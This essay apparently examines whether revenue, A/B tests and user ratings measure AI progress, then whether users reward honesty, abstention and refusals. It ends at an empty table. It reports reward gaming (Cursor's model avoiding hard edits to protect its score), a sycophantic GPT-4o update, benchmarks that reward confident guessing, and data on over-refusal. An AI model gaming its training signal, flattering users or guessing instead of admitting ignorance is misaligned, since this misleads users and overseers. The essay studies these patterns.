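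The accounts broadly support the run rates. Anthropic booked $4.585 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). That is about half its year-end run rate of $9 billion, as expected for a fast-growing company. If its run rate had climbed from $1 billion to $9 billion at a constant percentage rate, it would have booked about $3.6 billion for the year, and a straight-line climb would have given $5 billion. Revenue for July to September 2026, multiplied by four, comes to $68 billion, close to the run rate of $71 billion on 30 September.

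OpenAI has filed for a share sale confidentially, so outsiders still depend on leaks and interviews for its figures.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate, end of 2025 | over $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Latest run rate | about $50 billion (end of November 2026) | $81 billion (31 October 2026) |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
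| Source of the 2026 figures | mostly unnamed people | company filings |

Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to OpenAI, gives the company's November figure in *From Bad To Worse* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. The run rate had not grown in two months and was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook. About $3 billion of it came from advertising in ChatGPT, which depends more on the size of the audience than on the model's ability at tasks such as proving theorems. Anthropic's October figure appears in The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), and OpenAI's quarterly revenue in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

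### Why one company's revenue misleads

OpenAI's revenue run rate rose from $6 billion at the end of 2024 to over $20 billion at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's rose from about $1 billion to $9 billion. At 15 ECI points per tenfold rise in revenue, this growth implies gains of about 8 points for OpenAI and 14 for Anthropic.

The frontier gained about 12 points in 2025, judging by Epoch AI's scores. OpenAI's o1, the leader in December 2024, scored 142.7, and Claude Opus 4.5, a leader in November 2025, scored about 9 points more. Epoch AI's fitted trend rises by 14 points a year, and the 12-point estimate falls between these two figures. On that estimate, the frontier started 2026 near 155 and later gained about 18 more points to reach 173.

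| Revenue used | Growth in 2025 | Implied ECI gain | Growth in 2026, to autumn | Implied ECI gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.3 times | 8 | 2.5 times | 6 |
| Anthropic | 9 times | 14 | 9 times | 14 |
| Both together | 4.1 times | 9 | 4.5 times | 10 |
| *Measured gain at the frontier* | | *12* | | *18* |

A company's revenue is the size of the market multiplied by the company's share of it. Because the relation uses logarithms, the implied gain splits into a part for each:

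$$15\log_{10}\frac{R_{\text{end}}}{R_{\text{start}}} = 15\log_{10}\frac{T_{\text{end}}}{T_{\text{start}}} + 15\log_{10}\frac{s_{\text{end}}}{s_{\text{start}}}$$

In this formula, $T$ is total revenue and $s$ is the company's share. If we treat OpenAI and Anthropic as the whole market, growth in total revenue contributed 9 points in 2025. Anthropic's share rose from 14% to 31%, which added 5 points, while OpenAI's fell from 86% to 69%, which subtracted about 1. The estimate from Anthropic's revenue alone was closer to the measured gain in both years, but only because customers moving from one company to the other happened to make up for slow growth in the total.

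Shares can also change much faster than capability. On OpenRouter, OpenAI's share of what businesses spent on the two companies rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% after the launch of GPT-6, then fell back to the mid-30s, according to the Wall Street Journal's chart. In a market of constant size, a fall from 60% to 35% would imply a loss of 3.5 ECI points, though none of OpenAI's models had become worse. The swing is still useful evidence of whose models buyers preferred that month.

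An industry total removes these transfers between companies, so it is the better figure to compare with progress across the field. A full total would also include Google, xAI and the Chinese developers. It would have to leave out apps that resell models, because adding a coding app's subscription income to its payments to Anthropic counts the same money twice. However, a total can't confirm any single developer's claim about its own model.

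Accounting errors have little effect on the comparison because it uses logarithms. Mistaking $50 billion for $70 billion changes the implied capability by only about 2 points, or two months of progress at Epoch AI's rate. For the same reason, revenue is an imprecise measure. A new price list could easily change it by 17%, which would look the same as a point of progress.

### What moves revenue besides capability

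*Subsidised prices.* PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was larger than its revenue. Part of that loss came from research and from training future models, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI sells each answer below cost. But customers aren't covering what the company spends, and some might buy less if prices rose enough to cover it.

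Subsidized pricing is a poor explanation for Anthropic's recent growth. The company's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, while revenue grew fourteenfold. If ever deeper discounts had driven that growth, the percentage would normally have risen.

Some of an AI company's customers may also be its investors or suppliers. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Google, Microsoft and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD agreed to put $26 billion into Anthropic's share sale, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Critics call such deals circular because money can leave a company as an investment and return as a sale.

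Circular deals inflate suppliers' revenue more directly than AI developers' revenue. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on chips, the chip maker books $10 billion of revenue and the AI company books none. Such deals inflate the AI company's revenue only if the investor, or a company it finances, also buys the AI company's models. Even if all the revenue from Anthropic's five largest customers were circular, and none had been a year earlier, removing it would lower the implied capability gain by less than 2 points.

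Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These customers probably include other AI laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers. A laboratory has little reason to buy those answers unless they are better than its own model's, so the payments are evidence of Claude's capability. But if Anthropic managed to block these buyers, it would lose that revenue without Claude becoming any less capable.

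Revenue tends to understate AI progress where rivals catch up quickly, because competition pushes down the price of a job that several companies can do equally well. A reader of the AI Futures Project's forecast objected that capability could rise indefinitely while competition held revenue down. For example, if the price of machine translation fell by 90% and customers tripled their use, translation revenue would fall by 70%. The formula would convert this into a loss of 8 ECI points, although the models were as good as before and people were translating three times as much.

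*Capacity limits.* A developer can't earn money from requests it has no computers to serve. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term deals in the third quarter, at a much higher price than it pays under long contracts. The company named this as a main cause of its return to an operating loss. Paying extra for capacity at short notice suggests that demand had exceeded the company's plans.

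The same quarter shows how hard it is to explain a change in growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140% between the first and second quarters and by 47% between the second and third, a slowdown that Nolan (2026) also reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The relation would give almost 6 points of progress for the first increase and 2.5 for the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to a period when Claude was less useful relative to its rivals, because people disliked several Opus models and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If he is right about the rivals, revenue reflected Claude's quality relative to theirs rather than progress at the frontier, which OpenAI was advancing in the same months.

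A business has to notice a new ability, test it, approve a budget and reorganise work around it before its spending rises much, so revenue lags behind capability. If the lag were constant and capability rose steadily, revenue would still grow at the right rate, only a few months late, but the lag distorts the comparison when progress speeds up.

Revenue may have lagged behind capability in 2026. The frontier score rose 18 points, which should have multiplied revenue by about 16, but the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic grew only 4.5 times. The AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 in August, so about 12 of the 18 points came after that, and the latest revenue figures are from October and November. Buyers have had little time to act on the newest models. It is also possible that the relation between score and revenue, which was fitted to the leading company up to August, no longer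 holds.

### Test scores and the size of the economy

Sceptics ask why AI's economic effects are so small when its test scores are so high. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all the problems on the hardest level of FrontierMath, yet OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion equals only 0.1% of the world's annual output of $118 trillion. One reader of the AI Futures Project's forecast argued that much of even this revenue comes from companies running trials and from deals that suppliers finance. Trials probably don't account for most of Anthropic's income, given how many customers spend more than $10 million a year, but this doesn't explain the gap between AI's test scores and its economic effects.

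Revenue can understate the benefits of AI, because buyers may pay far less than they gain. If competition brings the price of an hour's programming help down to a few cents, the industry's revenue will stay small however much programmers benefit. This explanation for low revenue would be more convincing if the benefits showed up elsewhere, but productivity studies so far have found much smaller effects on finished products than on the amount of code written.

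Another reply is that the effects are still to come. At the end of 2024 the two companies' combined run rate was about 0.006% of world output, and that share has grown roughly nineteenfold in under two years. If it kept growing fourfold or fivefold a year, it would reach 1% in about a year and a half. But such growth can stop without warning, as OpenAI's did in the autumn.

One can also concede much of the sceptics' point and hold that benchmark scores and revenue figures are both accurate but measure different things. Benchmarks consist of self-contained problems with clear answers, while most paid work depends on scattered information, other people's decisions and responsibility for the result. On this view, a model can improve enormously on benchmarks and still be unable to take over most jobs.

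Someone who believes in rapid progress can fit any revenue figure to that belief by taking high revenue as confirmation that models are capable and attributing low revenue to falling prices or slow buyers. Read that way, revenue is not evidence for or against progress. Anyone who wants to count high revenue in favour of progress therefore has to say beforehand what level would count against it.

A participant in the discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) suggested a possible marker of progress: whether spending on AI for coding looks likely to overtake the combined income of all software engineers. This is easier to interpret than a raw total because it compares AI with the labour it might replace. Spending at that level would be strong evidence of capability, but lower spending would not rule it out, since cheap AI could do most of the world's programming without ever costing as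 much as the programmers did.

Future revenue can test two explanations for the 2026 shortfall. If buyers are merely slow, the leading developers' combined revenue should keep rising steeply through 2027 even if the ECI stops rising. If revenue levels off near its present total while scores keep rising, and neither price cuts nor a shortage of computers can account for it, the sceptics will have the better explanation.

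## Tracing a signal back to one research result

Each release of an AI product combines many research results, such as cleaner training data, a change to the model's internal design, a new training method or a better search tool. Customers pay for the finished product, so those who like it can't tell which of these results helped.

### Why a release rarely credits one change

The coding company Cursor built its new model using larger-scale training, more complex practice tasks and new learning methods, according to *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor also changed how the model communicates and how much effort it puts into each task.

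Frequent releases also make it harder to trace a change in usage to one research result. Cursor can release an updated model every five hours, so a weekly usage figure could average over more than 30 versions.

The effect of one change also depends on the others. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute several well-known improvements save when training small language models. Multiplying the savings from each improvement predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold.

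When the effects of two changes overlap, the credit each one gets depends on how researchers measure it. Suppose either change alone raises a test score by 3 points, and both together raise it by 4. Researchers who add one change to the old model will credit it with 3 points, but those who remove it from the new model will credit it with only 1. Even the company's own researchers may have no single correct way to divide the credit.

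A series of faults at Anthropic in spring 2026 raised the same problem when quality fell. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three causes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
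- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. It removed this on 20 April.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints on 14 April, after Anthropic had undone two of the changes and before it made the third.

Users correctly noticed a problem that Anthropic's internal tests had at first missed. But engineers needed an ablation, which means removing one part of a system and measuring what changes, to find the effect of the length instruction. They removed lines from the model's instructions and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the length instruction had lowered scores by 3%.

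### What an A/B test can isolate

An A/B test gives a company its most precise user signal, because the two groups' products can differ in only one way. Cursor ran such a test on semantic search, a tool that finds code by its meaning rather than by matching exact text. Jain (2025), in *Improving agent with semantic search*, reports that both groups used the same model, but only one group's model had the tool. Users with the tool kept 0.3% more of the code the model wrote, and 2.6% more on large projects with at least 1,000 files.

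Small effects like these take many users to detect. If a proportion $p$ of users do something, such as keep the model's code, and a company wants to detect a change of $\delta$ in that proportion, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

users. This is the yes-or-no version of a rule that Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) call widely adopted. The difference between the two groups' results has a standard error of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. To limit false alarms to 5%, the company accepts a result only if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that bar, the true difference must be about 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in total. Setting $\delta$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives a multiplier of 15.7, which the rule rounds to 16.

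Detecting a change from 50% to 50.5% therefore takes $16 \times 0.25 / 0.005^2$, or 160,000 users in each group.

| Change from 50% | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 1 point | 40,000 |
| 0.5 points | 160,000 |
| 0.1 points | 4,000,000 |

A change that helps only some users is harder to detect. Suppose a tool raises the success rate by 5 points for the tenth of users who need it and does nothing for the rest. The average gain is half a point, so the test needs 160,000 users per group instead of 1,600. Testing only the cases where the change helps most avoids this problem. Cursor separately reported an effect almost nine times as large for large projects, so a test limited to those projects would need roughly a 75th as many observations if everything else were equal.

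Two groups of 160,000 make up only about 0.03% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but even the largest companies can't test every change. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) report in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* that Meta's tests of an AI assistant take seven days each, compete for limited slots, and typically settle only a handful of the comparisons that teams want. Testing fifty changes separately would also produce two or three false alarms on average if none had any effect, and would miss the interactions between them.

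Meta's results suggest that A/B tests detect a new generation of model far more reliably than a single refinement. Across eight tests, engagement differed clearly in all 35 comparisons between models from different capability tiers, but in only 33 of 78 comparisons between models from the same tier. Many of the comparisons come from the same test, so they aren't fully independent.

A clear difference in an A/B test isn't always an improvement. Users in OpenAI's test liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The choice of measure matters too. In November 2025, GitHub tested an update to a Copilot feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose by 26.5%, but the feature made 24.5% fewer suggestions. If acceptance is a share of the suggestions shown, programmers accepted about 4.5% fewer in total. They may still have been better off with fewer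 interruptions, but the acceptance rate alone makes the feature look much more productive.

Outsiders rarely see these tests, and the published ones leave out a lot. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor's users kept 2.28% more of an updated model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, but it gives no group sizes or margins of error. The updated model was also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied replies.

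Cursor also trains the model on users' responses. In training, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the scoring. Avoiding difficult work could raise the share of a model's edits that users keep, so outsiders would also need to know how many edits it attempted.

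### Anonymous models on public platforms

Developers sometimes put an unreleased model on a public platform under a codename. This is like an A/B test run partly outside the company, since people choose the model without knowing who made it and the platform measures their usage. On 20 August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter. Developers were impressed, according to The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers*, although nobody knew which company was keeping their prompts and the model's answers.

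Ox Alpha was free, and SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that one coding tool offered almost unlimited use of it. As with Grok Code Fast 1, heavy use may reflect its price more than its quality.

Such a launch also lacks a control group, because users pick the model themselves instead of being randomly assigned the new version or an older one. Arena's private tests do assign models at random, but only the developer sees the results. In a better public test, the platform would list two anonymous versions that differ in one respect, charge the same price for both, and split requests between them at random. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's account of the difference.

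### Results that users feel as price or speed

Some research makes a model cheaper or faster without improving its answers. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that semantic search cut the time per task by 2% with no change in quality. A ten-minute task would finish 12 seconds sooner, which few users would notice. At Cursor, a similar tool raised accuracy on questions about code by an average of 12.5%. The two companies ran different tests on different products, so users' reactions to one product are a poor guide to the value of semantic search itself.

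Small savings in computing can add up to a large one. Gundlach and colleagues start from an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Customers get these gains as lower prices or as better models at the old price. In 2025, OpenRouter's customers mostly used falling prices to move to better models.

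Buyers can't tell from a lower price what caused it. If the price of a task falls tenfold, better algorithms might account for a factor of 2.5, faster chips for 2 and a smaller profit margin for another 2 (invented figures). A company could also offer the same price simply by accepting a loss.

Other research shows its value too late for current customers to judge it. Researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the design that the Transformer replaced needed about 8 times as much computing to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They estimate the Transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets. Anyone who had judged it on a small model would have greatly underestimated it. These estimates extrapolate from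 models far smaller than commercial ones, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Much research never reaches a product. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the training runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Some of this work shapes the final model, and some is useful because it rules out an idea. For example, GitHub first trained its edit-prediction model on finished code changes and found that it did worse than an ordinary language model. Users had no part in that finding, but it led GitHub to record how programmers edit code as they work.

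### What researchers rely on day to day

Researchers need an answer within hours or days, so they mostly use measures they can calculate themselves. The most common is training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text it is learning from. They also check the loss on text kept out of training, because a model can memorise its training text. For skills such as coding, they use benchmarks, including unpublished internal ones.

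Measures like these let researchers assign credit step by step. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI system that redesigned an image-recognition model and kept the changes that helped. The study attributes about four-fifths of a 27-point gain in accuracy to the first change the system kept. That change was made to the weakest version of the model, so its share might have been smaller if it had come later.

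A benchmark can also compare two models more precisely than an A/B test, because both models answer the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises both scores, and the error cancels when researchers subtract one from the other. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference is

$$\text{Var}(\text{difference}) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

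In a standard A/B test, the groups contain different people, so the correlation $\rho$ between their results is about zero. If the correlation were 0.8, the variance of the difference between them would be a fifth as large, and so would the sample needed. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi and Ushiku, 2026) finds that, because the groups' results are uncorrelated, an A/B test can pick the worse of two algorithms more often than a test on past data, even though it measures each algorithm more accurately.

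Internal tests may not match what happens with users. Cursor reduces this problem by drawing the tasks in its benchmark, CursorBench, from real user sessions. But users change what they ask when the model changes. People who discover that a new model can handle a whole project may stop asking it for short functions, and a fixed set of old prompts would miss that. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) concludes that a comparison on fixed prompts can't by itself predict the result of a live test.

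Li and colleagues tried to make that prediction at Meta. They trained a program to estimate from a conversation whether the user would soon return, then used it to score candidate models on a fixed set of conversations. The scores pointed in the wrong direction in 31 of the 35 comparisons between capability tiers. A formula that combined the scores with other information, including each model's tier, pointed in the right direction in 33 of the 35 and never in the wrong one. The team could correct the scores only because it had live results to compare them with.

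### Checking a company and checking a finding

The market is a much better check on companies than on experiments. Suppose a release contains fifty changes, and 25 of them add one point of quality each while the other 25 subtract half a point each (these numbers are invented). The release is 12.5 points better than the last one, so customers are right to prefer it, even though half of the research results behind it were wrong. If the company had caught twenty of the harmful changes, the gain would have been 22.5 points. Customers can't tell a company with many good ideas and poor checks from one with fewer good ideas and careful checks.

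A company that keeps producing better models is probably doing something right, since a company with very poor checks on its research would eventually fall behind its rivals. But its success is evidence about its research as a whole, including how it chooses which results to use. This weakens the argument from users and buyers, that people can trust research whose results sell. Someone who hands capabilities research to an AI system could learn from sales that the whole programme works, but not whether any one of its conclusions is correct.

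Other researchers can provide an outside check on an individual finding by repeating the experiment. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) retested 11 optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, against the standard one. Many of the published speed-ups came from comparing a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one. With fair tuning, most of the advantage disappeared, and the best methods were only about 1.1 times as fast as the standard one on the largest model tested (1.2 billion parameters). Customers couldn't have found this, because a company could build a good product with any of these methods. But researchers can repeat an experiment only if its method is public, and the study didn't test models as large as the leading commercial ones.

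## Whether users reward honesty, admitted uncertainty and refusals

An honest model will sometimes give answers people don't enjoy reading. It may warn that it could be wrong, admit that it doesn't know, or turn down a request. If users rewarded such answers, their votes and spending would provide an outside check on honesty as well as capability.

### When a model admits that it doesn't know

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, together with an AI's answers. Some answers were correct, and others were false versions the researchers had deliberately generated. In four of the five groups, two or four of the 18 answers were statements that the AI was unable to answer, and two of these groups also saw a reason, such as conflicting information. People rated their satisfaction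 with each answer from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Correct | about 3.8 |
| False | about 3.0 |
| Unable to answer, with a reason (2 of 18 answers) | 1.91 |
| Unable to answer, with a reason (4 of 18 answers) | 1.41 |
| Unable to answer, no reason | 1.23 to 1.24 |

The first two rows combine the average of 3.38 from the group that saw no refusals with the gap of about 0.75 points between correct and false answers.

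People rated the false answers 0.82 points less accurate than the correct ones, so the false answers did not simply fool them. People were still more satisfied with a false answer than with no answer. A developer that trained a model on these ratings would teach it to guess even when the guess was certain to be wrong.

The refusals did not significantly change people's overall opinion of the AI, including how much they trusted it and whether they meant to use it again. The exception was people who strongly disliked uncertainty, who rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others. They were also worse than other people at telling correct answers from false ones.

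In this experiment, participants did not trust an AI's answers more when it sometimes declined to answer. Extra trust would have been a mistake, because the researchers replaced correct and false answers with refusals in equal numbers, leaving half of the remaining answers correct in every group. A model that declined mainly when it would have been wrong would give people a better reason to trust its other answers. The participants also hadn't asked the questions themselves, and they lost nothing by accepting a false answer.

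### Doubt in the wording

Arena users were less likely to vote for answers that mentioned a limitation of the model, such as being unable to predict a football team's line-up, but then attempted the task. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied 49,938 Arena comparisons that each involved a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program to sort the rest. The program was right 88% of the time on answers held back for testing. Answers with such a disclaimer won 30% of their votes, compared with 36% for ordinary answers, and won 25% when paired with an ordinary answer. After allowing for the models involved and the length of the answers, the disclaimer lowered their win rate by about 10 percentage points.

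Other evidence is mixed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites research in which people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. But *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of doubt increased trust, satisfaction and accuracy on a task. Warnings are a nuisance if they appear on every answer, but they help people decide what to check if they appear mainly on wrong ones. Such selective warnings also reduce the overreliance on wrong answers that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) warns of when models fail to express uncertainty.

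Calibration is the match between how confident a model sounds and how often it is right. The wording of current models' answers gives users little to judge it by. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40%, compared with about 44% for all answers, so the absence of a hedge should barely reassure a reader. When a question lacked a necessary detail, the models pointed this out or stated their assumptions in only 27 of 471 answers, and 52% of those answers were wrong.

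Users can discover poor calibration only by checking answers. Suppose a model sounds 90% sure but is right 70% of the time. A user who checked 20 answers and became suspicious after five or more errors would catch the problem about three times in four. At one check a month, 20 checks would take nearly two years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

### Scores that reward guessing

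Benchmarks can penalise doubt too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason models still state falsehoods confidently. Three of the four authors work for OpenAI. The paper also shows that a model trained to imitate text will make some false statements even if the text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

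Later training could teach the model to admit these gaps, but developers want high benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If one admits that it doesn't know the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets eight of them right, the first scores 60 and the second scores 68.

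Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

They propose adding a confidence target, $t$, to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

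$$E = p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for "I don't know", exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 75%, each wrong answer loses 3 points. The honest model in the example still scores 60, but the guesser loses 96 points for its 32 wrong guesses and scores −28.

User ratings can encourage guessing more strongly than these benchmarks do. A benchmark normally scores both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance as zero, whereas Nahar and colleagues' participants rated the wrong answer at least a point higher. Developers can still avoid training models to guess. OpenAI chooses its own reward signals and could reward admissions of ignorance in training, at the risk of ranking lower.

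Some evaluators now use scoring that allows for abstention, when a model declines to answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) names AA-Omniscience and FACTS as examples. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates products that look up documents before answering. It deducts four points for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 80%. *VB* (2026), a benchmark about what is visible in images, gives a quarter of a point for abstaining. But a correct answer scores the model's stated confidence, and a wrong answer scores zero regardless of confidence. This rewards overconfidence, because a model would do best by claiming to be 100% sure of every answer it gives.

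Kalai and colleagues also asked for changes to how established benchmarks are scored, which is harder than adding new ones. Stating a confidence target may not be enough, however. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), raising the target barely changed how often open models abstained. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* withholds its scoring rule from the products it tests, so it measures the behaviour customers get. But its ranking depends on a penalty the evaluator picked, and a different penalty could favour a product that abstains more or less often.

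A model can also make fewer errors by refusing more questions of every kind. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers but refused 57% of the questions that had an answer. *I-CALM* (2026) makes a model give its best guess after it abstains, so researchers can count how many abstentions prevented an error and how many withheld a correct answer.

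### Refusals on ethical grounds and for lack of ability

A model may refuse because it can't do a task, such as giving today's gold price without access to current data, or because it treats the request as harmful, illegal or otherwise improper. Arena's voters dislike both, but they punish ethical refusals more. Pasch found these results:

| Answer | Share of answers | Win | Tie | Loss | Win rate against an ordinary answer |
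|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 31% | 33% | not applicable |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 3.2% | 16% | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 2.7% | 8% | 41% | 51% | 4% |

After adjusting for the models and the length of their answers, refusing on ethical grounds lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and refusing for lack of ability lowered it by 21. If ties count as half a win, a model that refused one extra prompt in 20 on ethical grounds would lose about 12 points on Arena's scale, nearly half the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. Current voters may react differently.

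Arena's format makes refusals look worse, because a voter who sees a refusal usually also sees an answer from the other model. If the other model invents a gold price, the honest refusal looks needlessly unhelpful unless the voter looks up the price.

Voters make some allowance for refusals that seem warranted. Pasch used OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects categories such as violence and illegal activity, to check the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. The tool flagged only 30% of them. The rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43% on flagged prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on unflagged ones. Even on flagged prompts, refusals lost about four times as often as they won. The tool is a rough guide, since it can miss a harmful request or flag a harmless one.

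People's reactions to a refusal may depend more on how the model refuses than on why the user asked. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of 480 people, the type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%. People reacted worst to flat refusals and least badly to partial answers. A developer could therefore improve its ratings by softening its refusals without getting any better at deciding which requests to refuse.

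*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users do, but found no such gap for refusals due to lack of ability. A leaderboard that replaced its voters with AI judges would hide much of the penalty users give ethical refusals. It wouldn't be a better test of whether those refusals were justified, because the judges may favour them regardless.

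### Whether people leave after a refusal

A lost vote doesn't show that someone will stop using a model. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used conversation logs from two public collections to study whether people kept chatting after a refusal. Model outputs are partly random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after refusals and after answers, looking only at prompts with some sign of risky content.

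Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of people who continued the conversation by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. The drop was 17.4 points for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 13.4 for the November version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. The method assumes that the refused and answered conversations were otherwise alike, but a user's wording could have influenced both the refusal and the decision to leave.

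A simple comparison would have overstated some of these losses, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. Koala-13b users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the estimate fell to 3 points, and could have been zero, after Kireyev accounted for the prompts.

Users who continue a conversation aren't always satisfied. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, though the estimate was very uncertain. When they did continue, they repeated or escalated the refused request 78% of the time. Leaving can also be a good outcome if the person wanted help with something harmful. The figures therefore can't show whether a refusal was warranted, and Kireyev's analysis doesn't separate ethical refusals from those due to lack of ability. It also covers only the next message, on research sites that attract enthusiasts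 and testers, so it can't show whether paying customers would cancel.

### When mistakes come back to the user

Votes reward factual accuracy to some extent. Jung and colleagues found that the Chinese model MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall on Arena but first on maths prompts, where it was the fourth most accurate. Whether people also prefer an admission of ignorance to an unreliable answer depends on how serious a mistake would be for them.

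Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to a user, no answer is worth 0, and acting on a wrong answer is worth $-L$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right is then worth $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above $L/(1+L)$. This threshold works like a confidence target set by the user's stakes. An Arena voter who asks a question out of curiosity loses almost nothing from a wrong answer, so $L$ is close to zero and almost any answer is better than none. A lawyer who might cite an invented court case could put $L$ at 9, and should want an answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

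People can react only to the errors they discover. If a user discovers a share $d$ of the errors and takes the rest for correct answers, the apparent value of an answer is

$$1 - (1-p)\,d\,(1+L)$$

If a right answer is worth +1 to the lawyer and a wrong one −9, answers from a model that is right 80% of the time are worth −1 on average, so the lawyer would be better off with "I don't know". A lawyer who discovers every error will see this. A lawyer who discovers only 30% of the errors and counts the rest as right answers will value the answers at +0.4 on average, and the model that guesses will seem better than the one that admits ignorance. This remains true until the lawyer discovers at least half of the errors.

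On this account, users reward honesty when they learn of the errors and bear the cost. Studies of other questions provide a rough test:

| | User bears the cost | User bears little or no cost |
|---|---|---|
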